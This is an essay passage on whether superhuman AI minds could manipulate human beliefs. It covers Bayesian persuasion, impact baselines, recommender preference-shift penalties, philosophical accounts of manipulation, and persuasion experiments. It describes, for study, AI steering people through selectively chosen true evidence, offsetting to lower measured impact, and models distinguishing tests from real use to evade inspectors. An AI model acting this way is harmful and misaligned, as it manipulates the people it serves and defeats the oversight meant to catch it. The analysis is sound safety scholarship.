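When a result incriminates someone, the judge calculates that 30 of the 60 people with such results are guilty, which is exactly 50%, so she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she sides with the prosecutor in a tie, but incriminating slightly fewer innocent people would remove the tie and have almost the same effect.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

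The prosecutor cannot do better than this, because a rational judge's beliefs must still average 30% across all cases. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, so the judge can convict at most 60% of the time. This constraint limits honest steering, but it also hides the steering from anyone who checks only the judge's average belief, which stays at 30%.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored the report and acquitted everyone. With a full investigation, she would have been right every time. Whether the prosecutor has harmed her therefore depends on whether one compares her result with acquitting everyone or with a full investigation.

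A cap on information would not have helped her either. The prosecutor's investigation gives her about 0.28 bits per case, and a full investigation would give her about 0.88, so a cap between the two would block the full investigation and still allow the prosecutor to steer her.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this kind of steering works whenever the listener would not already do what the speaker wants and a small change in belief would not alter what she does. Many yes-or-no decisions meet these conditions, such as whether to sign a contract or leave a church. The speaker doesn't have to be hostile. They find that bringing the two sides' interests closer can sometimes reduce how much the speaker reveals.

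The prosecutor needs to know what the judge believes beforehand. If the judge actually thought that only 25% of defendants were guilty, the same incriminating result would raise her estimate of the probability of guilt to about 44%, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting beliefs. A superhuman mind that could predict each listener's starting beliefs would seldom have that problem.

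The judge in this model is unusually helpless because she cannot order her own tests or hear from the defence. Someone who could question several independent superhuman minds would be harder to steer. But the prosecutor also follows a stricter rule than most proposals would impose. Unlike the adviser who talked a woman out of her religion, the prosecutor reports every result and steers the judge only by choosing what to investigate. Banning both lying and withholding results would not prevent this.

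### Channels and standards

A workable definition would need a list of permitted channels and a standard for what passes through them. The list might allow a superhuman mind to answer questions people ask it, or to teach through human teachers. The definition would forbid influence by any other route, such as an implant, a secret change to someone's news feed, or a friend the AI has coached. Inspectors could enforce much of this without judging whether any message was manipulative.

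The list would still be hard to write, because superhuman minds would affect what people see in many ways that nobody intends as communication. If these minds grew the food or ran the trains, the list would have to include the effects of that work, or the law would forbid the help along with the manipulation. Goguen and Meseguer advised designers to first find out what a particular community needs, then write a formal rule, model the system and prove that the system follows the rule. They considered only the proof purely mathematical.

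The standard for what passes through would be harder still to define. It would have to require accuracy, but the prosecutor's example suggests it should also cover how the speaker chose the evidence. A law could require a superhuman mind to look for whatever would most help the listener decide correctly, rather than whatever is most likely to produce a particular decision. In the courtroom, that means the full investigation. The requirement is much less clear for the woman asking about her religion, who has time to hear perhaps six considerations out of thousands. Believers and atheists would choose different ones, and each side could sincerely say its six would help her most.

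## Influence compared with what?

A change in people's beliefs counts as interference by superhuman minds only if something else would have happened without them. Researchers call that alternative the baseline. Goguen and Meseguer could test a computer for interference by deleting one group's commands and running the machine again, but nobody can rerun history without the superhuman minds. If they are always present, nobody can observe the baseline.

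In a hypothetical valley, people have lived for centuries with a deadly fever. Their priests are people who survived it, their main festival honours those it killed, and nursing the sick is their holiest act. Superhuman minds living nearby develop a cure and give it to everyone who asks, without mentioning the gods. Forty years later the fever is gone, hardly anyone wants to be a priest, and the festival is mostly a food market. Whether the superhuman minds interfered with this religion, and how much, depends on which baseline we compare the outcome with.

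### The valley as it was

The easiest baseline to measure is the state before contact. Observers could record what people believed on the day before the cure arrived and count every later difference as influence.

But cultures also change by themselves. AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop machines from causing needless damage, or "side effects", on the way to a goal. One method gives a machine points for its task and subtracts points for how far the world has moved from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a machine crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a machine that loses points for any irreversible change from the starting state has a reason to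 take the dish off the belt.

The same rule would give the neighbours a reason to stop the valley's people from changing their own minds. If a young priest began to preach that the fever was not sacred, the rule would favour the neighbours talking her out of it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulated 1,000 people whose AI assistants pulled them towards their own past values. Their circumstances kept changing, and they learned from experience which values suited the new circumstances. For a single person in steadily changing circumstances, the assistant multiplies the lag between circumstances and values by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person. Both are 0.1 by default, which doubles the lag. After a sudden large change, people with weak assistants recovered quickly,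 but people with strong ones stayed stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances. They kept using their assistants because person and assistant still agreed.

The model's assumptions make this result likely, because its assistants can only pull people towards the past and every situation has a best set of values. The risk is still real for the valley, where assistants that faithfully served the old values could keep people training as fever nurses long after the last patient had recovered.

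### The valley without the neighbours

A better comparison might be with how the valley's history would have gone if the neighbours had never been there. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence in roughly this way. Under its definition, an AI influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their preferences could develop, compared with the AI doing nothing. The young priest's own doubts would then not count against the neighbours.

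Nobody knows what that history would have been, though. If human doctors would have found the cure ten years later, the neighbours only brought the religion's decline forward. If no human would ever have found it, the neighbours caused the whole decline. Staying close to that history might also be bad, since it could include centuries more of the fever. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that comparison with no intervention helps to limit manipulation but is not enough where people's existing preferences encode harms such as addiction or discrimination.

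The neighbours' absence could also mean either that nobody ever switched them on or that they are there but do nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) mention in a footnote to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that these differ, because an agent can influence its environment just by being present.

Suppose the valley's neighbours have the cure and keep quiet about it. Parents still know that someone across the river could probably save their child. The priests have to explain why the gods put such neighbours there, or why the neighbours don't help. A religion about enduring the fever may turn into one about waiting for rescue. If we measured influence against a baseline of silent neighbours, this change wouldn't count, because the baseline would already include it.

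A rule that keeps the world close to how it would be without the neighbours can also produce absurd behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a machine that earns points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The machine therefore collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Under such a rule, the neighbours would have a reason to cure the fever, take the credit and bring the fever back. If the rule covered only beliefs, they would have a reason to sustain the old faith with propaganda, manipulating people to reduce their own measured influence.

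Greater intelligence makes this baseline harder to use. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world almost any action leads to a very different future. A strong penalty for departing from the baseline therefore stops an AI from doing anything, while a weak one allows real harm. The pressure to do nothing grows as the AI gets better at predicting details. A superhuman mind might foresee how one child's recovery would alter friendships, marriages and opinions across the valley for a century, and conclude that it could not safely treat anyone. Measuring only broad features, such as attendance at the festival, would help somewhat, but small causes can change those too.

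Researchers can sometimes observe part of what would have happened without the influence. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook. These people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But they still lived among Facebook users, in a country whose politics Facebook may already have changed. Studies of social media also use different baselines. According to Carroll and colleagues, some researchers compare a platform's feed with posts in chronological order, while others compare it with random posts, a rival's feed or no platform at all.

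### Staying close to natural drift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to turn one of these baselines into a working safeguard. A recommender system is software that chooses what to show people, such as the next video. If its designers reward it for holding people's attention over a long period, it may learn to make their tastes easier to satisfy.

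The method starts with records of what earlier users saw and chose. A model learns from these records to estimate each user's preferences and predict how they will change. Designers can then simulate the same users with a new recommender before releasing it, and compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes they already trust. One safe shift is no change. The other is natural drift, which ideally means how preferences would develop in someone who could see everything available and fully control their own development. Since no such person exists, the researchers used people who saw random content.

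They tested the method on simulated users and scored each recommender in three ways. Engagement measures how well the recommended content suited users' tastes at the time. The other two scores judge the same content by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have had after natural drift. The penalised recommenders optimised all three scores, and the others optimised only engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting tastes | By natural drift | Sum |
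|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement because it moved nearly everyone to one set of tastes. Its negative scores mean that the users' earlier selves, and the people they would otherwise have become, would have disliked what they were now choosing. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on the learned model instead of the simulated users themselves, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it.

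The penalised systems were trained to raise the sum, so these numbers show that the training worked, not that anyone was better off. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would be rewarded, and assumed a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. Real people may be harder to model. The method will also flag some harmless changes, since nobody can list every safe one.

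Something similar might work for what the neighbours tell the valley's people. An inspector could compare the effects of the answers the neighbours choose with the effects of answers drawn at random from everything true and relevant. This would not help to judge the cure, because the cure changed the religion by ending the fever, and randomly chosen answers would not show what would have happened if the fever had continued.

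### Doing nothing from now on

Another possibility is to accept the past and ask only what would happen if the neighbours stopped acting now. Krakovna and colleagues use a version called the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason for offsetting, because once the fever has gone, its absence is part of the baseline and the neighbours gain nothing by bringing it back. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, notes that comparing with inaction from now on also avoids the need to reconstruct a history that never happened.

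Someone still has to predict the future and choose how far ahead to look. If they made the comparison one year after the cure, they would find a religion almost unchanged.

Doing nothing can also be the most drastic choice. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. If the valley's clinics come to depend on the neighbours, the neighbours' withdrawal could bring back the fever, and perhaps the old religion too. Compared with that future, every ordinary day of treatment would count as a huge influence on people's beliefs.

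Under the stepwise baseline, an AI also gets no credit for fixing problems it caused. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a machine opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the machine closes the door. It receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so it has no reason to close it. Similarly, the neighbours would receive the penalty for the religious crisis when they handed over the cure, and helping the priests find a new role afterwards would count as further influence.

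If the baseline resets every day, a thousand slight nudges could transform the valley without any of them looking serious. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far a person's preferences may differ from a reference course, both at any moment and in total over time. The limit on the total would detect gradual influence, but only if the reference course doesn't move along with the person. They leave the choice of that course open.

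In a conversation, every option may influence the other person, including silence. Suppose a mother asks the neighbours whether her son's fever is a punishment. They answer all her other medical questions, so if they don't answer this one, she will probably guess that they think it isn't and don't want to upset her. A general rule against discussing religion would make their silence less revealing, but it would also influence her, because she would have to settle the question with only the priests' help.

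Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an AI's motive for steering people instead of limiting its effect on them. During training, the AI earns rewards as if people's beliefs had developed as they would have after some default action. It gains nothing by changing those beliefs, even if changing them would make its task easier. The method still needs a baseline, but a poor guess does less damage because the AI earns no extra reward for moving people away from it.

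The method can still have unintended effects, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only where these are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves while many influences pull on them. The valley's religion was not stable against a cure, and it would have declined just as fast whatever the neighbours' motives.

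### When influence changes the judge

It might be simpler to ask people whether they are happy with how they have changed than to work out what would have happened without the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI assistants, takes roughly this approach. It counts a change in someone's values as distorted if the AI caused it and the person does not endorse it, or if it conflicts with the person's "authentic values". But people may endorse a change because of the same influence that produced it.

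Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how this can reward manipulation. In its example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either show him some, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone. Before conversion, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Afterwards, he rates being shown them at +100. If the AI tries to please Bob as he is at each moment, converting him scores −100 on the first step and +100 on every later one. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. So an AI that plans more than two steps ahead will convert Bob, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

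The paper examines eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should serve when preferences change.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Any manipulation passes if the victim ends up content |
| Those the person had at the start | People can't outgrow old views, or may get a life they come to hate |
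| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and harmful influence may still pay |
| Those at each moment, but the AI must leave their natural course unchanged | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
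| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | A single objection can block everything |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either lead to undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. In the valley, the first rule would reward the neighbours for making everyone easy to satisfy. The last would forbid the cure if anyone could come to regard the fever as a holy trial, even if every patient begged for treatment. These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they are too small to show how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

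A second example shows why a better formula may not be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to Bob's conversion, but a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike. The two cases differ in what the AI did and why the person changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that AI should take account of legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and may ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them.

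### What people would conclude on reflection

Some philosophers would judge a change by what people would want if they were fully informed, calm and impartial. By that standard, the loss of the valley's religion would be no cause for complaint if the people there would have given it up anyway after learning everything about the fever and thinking it over.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state, which in one version of the theory requires knowing and perceiving everything. They also doubt that each person has a single set of true preferences. In the valley, one fully informed priest might decide that a microbe had fooled her ancestors, and another that the religion had always been about caring for the sick, whatever made them ill. If both conclusions are reasonable, ideal reflection doesn't provide a baseline. The neighbours would also be the best at predicting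 how reflection would end, and they could defend almost any influence by saying that people would eventually have agreed to it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a more modest test for nudges, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. People should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Bob's conversion fails this test because he objected beforehand. The cure passes for parents who wanted it and were still glad of it forty years later. It is less clear whether the end of the festival passes, since nobody had told the parents that the cure might lead to it.

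### What people are entitled to

Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in *Coercion* (1969) when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. A threat would leave someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an offer would leave them better off. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers.

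A moral baseline gives clearer answers about the valley than any forecast. Suppose its people are entitled to cheap life-saving medicine, honest answers and freedom to practise their religion without pressure. Then offering a free cure is not interference, even if people stop going to the temples. Offering the cure only to families who give up their shrines is coercion, even though those families would be better off than they were with the fever. Withholding it to protect the religion wrongs the sick. Secretly trying to discredit the priests is interference, even if nobody changes their mind.

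But people disagree about who is entitled to what. A priest may say that the community has a right to raise its children in the faith, including the fever, and a mother may say that her son has a right to the medicine. The neighbours could also respect every entitlement on the list and still end the religion, so this baseline can't show how much of the change they caused.

A comparison with human helpers may be the most useful for that. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right reference might be a human tutor instead of no teaching. In the valley, the equivalent would be human doctors who arrived with the same cure. The religion would probably have declined then too, and the neighbours would be responsible only for the difference between the two declines. That difference might include people who dropped their gods because minds clever enough to end the fever didn't seem to believe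 in them. This comparison is also hypothetical, but human doctors have brought new cures to many religious communities, so there would at least be records to consult.

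## How could anyone tell whether a population's beliefs had been manipulated?

A baseline can show how much superhuman minds changed what people believe, but not whether they manipulated anyone, because a fair argument and a trick can change opinion by the same amount. A process test is meant to distinguish the two by how people came to hold a belief, while an outcome test is based on the belief itself or what follows from it. Both tests are hard to apply to one person and harder to apply to a country.

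### One message, three accounts of manipulation

In the earlier example, a superhuman mind knows that a woman deciding whether to support a new dam is afraid of floods. The mind might send her a message about flooding to win her support. Philosophers disagree about what would make this manipulation.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, describes it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The mind therefore manipulates the woman if it tries to make her more afraid than the danger warrants, but not if it makes her afraid of a real danger she has been ignoring. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what the standard should be. If the standard is the influencer's own opinion,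 a superhuman mind that sincerely overrates the danger can't manipulate her by scaring her. If the standard is the facts, identifying manipulation requires knowing how much fear a flood warrants, and the mind under suspicion may be the best judge of that.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this account, the mind manipulates the woman if it secretly chose the subject because floods frighten her, even if every word is accurate. Critics object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence.

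Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that it is also unclear what has to stay hidden for an influence to count as covert. It could be the goal, the psychological mechanism or the way the influencer produced the message. People could seldom work out why a superhuman mind chose one sentence over another, so if that is enough to make an influence covert, almost everything such a mind tells them is covert.

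On Klenk's own account, manipulators aim for an effect and don't care whether they reveal reasons to the other person. The mind manipulated the woman if it chose the flood message because it would work, and would have appealed to her grief for the valley if that had worked better. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require trickery, secrecy or even intention, so a recommender system that selects posts only because they hold people's attention can also function manipulatively.

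| What the mind does | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Hidden exploitation (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly frightens her more than the danger warrants | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Describes the danger accurately, but secretly chose the subject because it frightens her | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
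| Frightens her more than the danger warrants, and tells her it is doing so | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Describes the danger accurately because flood control is the best reason for the dam | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

A superhuman mind could use the same accurate message, word for word, whether it chose the message for its effect or because it gave the best reason. Klenk makes the same point with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Inspectors would therefore need to know how the mind chose its words as well as what it said.

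People could sometimes find out whether an AI had manipulated them. In the persuasion experiments, one chatbot sent whichever reply a second model predicted would most change the person's mind. On Klenk's account, this is manipulation by design, even when the reply is true. The adviser who talked a woman out of her religion also manipulated her if it chose its six accurate reasons because they would sway her rather than because they were strong.

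Klenk's account probably suits superhuman minds best, because it doesn't require the victim to have missed something or an inspector to find a mistake. But it is so broad that a health department would count as manipulating smokers if it tested pictures of diseased lungs and printed whichever made the most smokers quit. None of the three accounts covers the algebra tutor whose pupil picks up the tutor's idea of fair play, because all of them exclude purely accidental influence.

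### How people came by their values

According to historical theories of autonomy, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how they acquired it. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) defends a related view about praise and blame. In one of Mele's examples, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. She doesn't seem responsible for what she does, even though someone who had developed the same values in the usual way would be.

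The philosopher Harry Frankfurt disagreed. He held that people are responsible for acting on a desire if they wholeheartedly endorse it and it fits the rest of their psychology, however they came to have it. An inspector who applied this standard to values would find nothing wrong with the new killer, who has no doubts.

Mele would excuse her if her old values, for which she was responsible, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and if recent manipulation that she didn't agree to changed those values suddenly and radically, leaving nothing of them that could help her resist. Ten years of friendship with a superhuman mind wouldn't meet these conditions, because none of the changes would have to be sudden. This doesn't show that slow influence is harmless, since Mele describes only one way of losing responsibility.

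Mele requires only that people lack a bad history, not that they have a good one. Inspectors could therefore look for particular episodes of manipulation without approving of how everybody grew up. But critics of historical theories point out that nobody chooses the values they absorb as a small child. It is hard to explain why those values are a person's own if implanted ones aren't.

John Christman's theory would be easier to turn into an interview. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes its conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The lack of resistance must also not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational.

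An inspector could show the woman a complete record of how she came to favour the dam and ask whether she objects to any of it. But some people would object to ordinary influences. A man who learns that he became a vegetarian mainly to impress a girlfriend may be embarrassed, but nobody manipulated him. The woman would also judge the record by her present standards, which the superhuman mind may have helped to form.

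### Judging by results

Outcome tests avoid these arguments about history, but the obvious ones give wrong answers. If someone wrote a correct belief into people's brains overnight, the population would pass a test of truth, even though they would have no reasons for the belief and no way to notice if the next one were false. People who had made an honest mistake would fail, and the test gives no answer about whether to value a festival or a dying language.

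Whether people end up better or worse off is also an unreliable sign of manipulation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, and Irving may have done the right thing, but an honest way would have been better. Honest advice can also end badly, as when a patient follows it and dies in an operation that was well worth the risk. Harm is more useful for deciding which manipulation to punish, and EU law bans manipulative AI practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

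A third test is whether people later approve of how they have changed. But anyone able to implant a belief can also implant approval of it. Bob, whom an AI converted to conspiracy theories, was delighted with the result, and Mele's killer presumably is too. A stricter version would tell people exactly what happened and then ask again. Susser and colleagues think that people who discover manipulation typically feel "played", so this might expose much of it. But if a superhuman mind wrote the explanation, it could make almost any history sound acceptable.

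### What Google DeepMind measured

Klenk and Hancock (2019) argued, in a reply to Susser and colleagues, that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology deprives people of their autonomy. The nine Google DeepMind experiments measured process and outcome separately, but they didn't measure autonomy.

Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate their position from 0 to 100, then had them either talk with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read slanted information cards. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements. Everyone then gave a second rating and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Because the cards were persuasive too, the comparison doesn't show the AI's full effect.

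The paper's counts give the following shares of people who started on the opposite side and switched.

| Subject | AI told to use manipulative techniques | AI given only the covert goal | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The AI had less effect on what people did. About 40% signed a petition on the policy after talking with it, compared with 34% after reading the cards. In finance, about 61% staked some of their bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52%. In health, the AI did not significantly change behaviour.

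To measure process, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But the share of people who changed their minds about the policies didn't differ significantly between these two conditions.

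People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The AI may have tried to frighten people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that fear backfires.

These results matter because a regulator would like to test an AI before its release, when the regulator can examine what the AI says but not how it affects the public. Since manipulative technique doesn't predict success, a regulator who counted manipulative phrases could reject an AI that persuades nobody and approve one that persuades much of the public. Companies could also train their models to avoid the phrases without making them any less influential. Counting how many people changed their minds would measure an AI's influence, but it wouldn't show whether they had good reasons.

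The link between technique and success may be stronger than it looked, because errors by the detector tend to hide a real connection. The detector was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on harder ones. The instruction to manipulate also seems to have mattered in health, where it raised the share of people who switched, although the researchers didn't count techniques there.

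Other detectors have done no better. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conditions the AI had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or helpful. The researchers then used four existing methods to judge the conversations for manipulation and persuasion. Only a general rating of the AI's persuasiveness was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the relationship was weak.

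### From one person to a country

Effects too small to notice in one person can matter in a population. Suppose superhuman minds raise support for the dam by one percentage point a year in a country of 50 million adults. That is half a million people in the first year, and within ten years the change could reverse the result of a close referendum. But researchers would need to compare about 39,000 people the minds had influenced with 39,000 they hadn't to have an 80% chance of detecting one year's change in an evenly divided country. Akbulut and colleagues accept that small harms to individuals can add up for a society, and that their experiments, which each pair one person with one AI, only partly address this.

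Each message may also be innocent on its own. A superhuman mind trying to build support for a dam might tell people who fear floods about flood control, and tell the unemployed about construction jobs. It might mention the farmland the dam would flood only to people who would oppose the project anyway. Each answer is true and relevant, and a fair-minded human adviser might have given any one of them. Someone could detect the steering only by comparing thousands of answers and noticing who was never told about the farmland.

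Even a large shift may have several causes. If the valley's religion declines, the cause could be the cure, a new road to the city, a scandal among the priests or something the superhuman minds said. People also manipulate one another. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. A rumour about the priests could spread through the valley this way without any superhuman mind repeating it.

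### Comparison groups, old surveys and records

The best way to separate these causes is to compare people who have more contact with superhuman minds to people who have less. People who avoid contact by choice make a poor comparison, since the most devout families may avoid it because they are devout. A government could instead introduce digital tutors in randomly chosen districts a year before the rest. If belief fell faster there, the tutors would be the likely reason.

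Introducing AI tutors in some districts a year before others would deprive children in the other districts of a year of better teaching, and delaying a medicine this way would be much harder to justify. People in different districts also talk to each other and watch the same news, so the tutors would indirectly influence both groups and the comparison would understate their effect. Once every district had tutors, there would be no group without them to compare against. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the tutors had influenced people, not whether they had manipulated anyone.

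Surveying people before contact would be cheaper and would delay nothing. It would record what they believed at the time, which is safer than relying on their memories after years of persuasion. The surveyors could also ask which future changes would alarm them. The valley's priests might say that if most children could no longer say the funeral prayer, something had gone wrong. The loss of the prayer wouldn't prove manipulation, but it would give later investigators a warning sign that the superhuman minds had no part in choosing.

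Surveys can't separate the influence of superhuman minds from changes in belief that would have happened anyway, and they cover only what somebody thought to ask. A superhuman mind could also use detailed answers to learn what people already believe and plan how to manipulate them, so the surveyors would have to keep the answers secret.

Of these tools, only records of what superhuman minds said to whom could reveal a pattern like the missing farmland. Inspectors could check whether people with different fears and opinions heard different facts. They could also pose as many kinds of people, ask about the dam, and compare the answers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A law-abiding mind would presumably treat inspectors like anyone else, but inspectors couldn't assume this.

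If a million people each talked with superhuman minds for an hour a day, and inspectors could check conversations only as fast as people held them, checking every conversation would take 125,000 inspectors working eight hours a day. Checking one in a thousand would take 125. A sample of that size could reveal a pattern across the population but would probably miss the manipulation of a few judges or ministers. Complete records would also let whoever held them read everyone's private conversations.

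AI could help detect changes in belief by reading people's conversations. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict people's new beliefs from their old ones and the conversation. Predicted and actual changes were moderately correlated, at about 0.4 to 0.5, but the predictions were typically wrong by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging over many people would cancel out random errors but not a consistent bias. One model overestimated the change by almost three points on average, which would make a drift of one point a year impossible to measure.

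These tools have different gaps, so they would work best together. If opinion shifted most in the districts that got tutors early, and records showed that the tutors there had left out the same inconvenient facts, the case for manipulation would be fairly strong. It would be stronger if the tutors' designers had rewarded them for changing people's opinions. None of these tools would detect much influence through people's surroundings unless the records also covered what the superhuman minds built and changed.

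Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Waiting would be unusually harmful here, because nobody can go back and survey what a population believed before contact.

### Could people trust their own verdict?

Suppose a country has collected all this evidence and appoints a jury of ordinary citizens to decide whether superhuman minds have manipulated the public. If these minds have done so, they have probably influenced the jurors too. They may have affected what the jurors count as a good reason, and the jurors may even ask the same minds to explain the statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, as one manipulative tactic, making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's advice.

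An acquittal is useful evidence against manipulation only if a manipulated jury would have been less likely to acquit. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the minds manipulated the public. Juries from an unmanipulated public would acquit them 90% of the time, and juries from a manipulated one 80% of the time. An acquittal then lowers the chance of manipulation only to about 18%. A conviction would be stronger evidence, raising the chance to about 33%, but manipulation would still be less likely than not.

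People's belief that they have been manipulated could also be the product of manipulation. A rival mind, or a politician using one, might persuade people that their honest advisers had deceived them. In the DeepMind experiments, casting doubt on other sources of information was one of the techniques associated with larger changes in belief. A public that suspected manipulation everywhere might be easy to turn against its most truthful sources.

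Still, heavy influence doesn't always destroy people's ability to judge it. Canada's residential schools controlled almost every hour of their pupils' lives, yet former pupils forced the country to investigate the schools. But the schools beat children and separated them from their families, which the children could recognise as wrong at the time. People whose views had shifted over years of pleasant and helpful conversation might have no such memories to draw on.

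A jury of outsiders would help. It could include people who have had little contact with superhuman minds, and people who depend on other superhuman minds that have no stake in the result. It could also check for warning signs that the population had chosen before contact. But jurors who have had little contact would be judging a way of life they don't know, and they might mistake any large change for corruption. For example, the valley's most traditional priests would be the least likely to have come under the neighbours' influence, but also the least likely to accept that anyone could lose faith for a good reason.

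## Does a mind that can predict you in detail invade your privacy?

A superhuman mind might work out people's secrets without any records of their private conversations. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI could conceivably violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking" if it built a detailed and accurate model of their inner thoughts from behaviour that anyone can observe. They compare this to software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a picture of them naked. Simple versions already exist, and the public disapproves of them.

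Suppose a retired teacher writes a weekly newspaper column about his garden, and a superhuman mind reads it, as anyone can. It concludes from his shrinking vocabulary that he has early dementia, and from how seldom he now mentions his wife that he no longer loves her. He has told nobody how he feels about her, and he doesn't yet know about the dementia.

### Rules about collecting data

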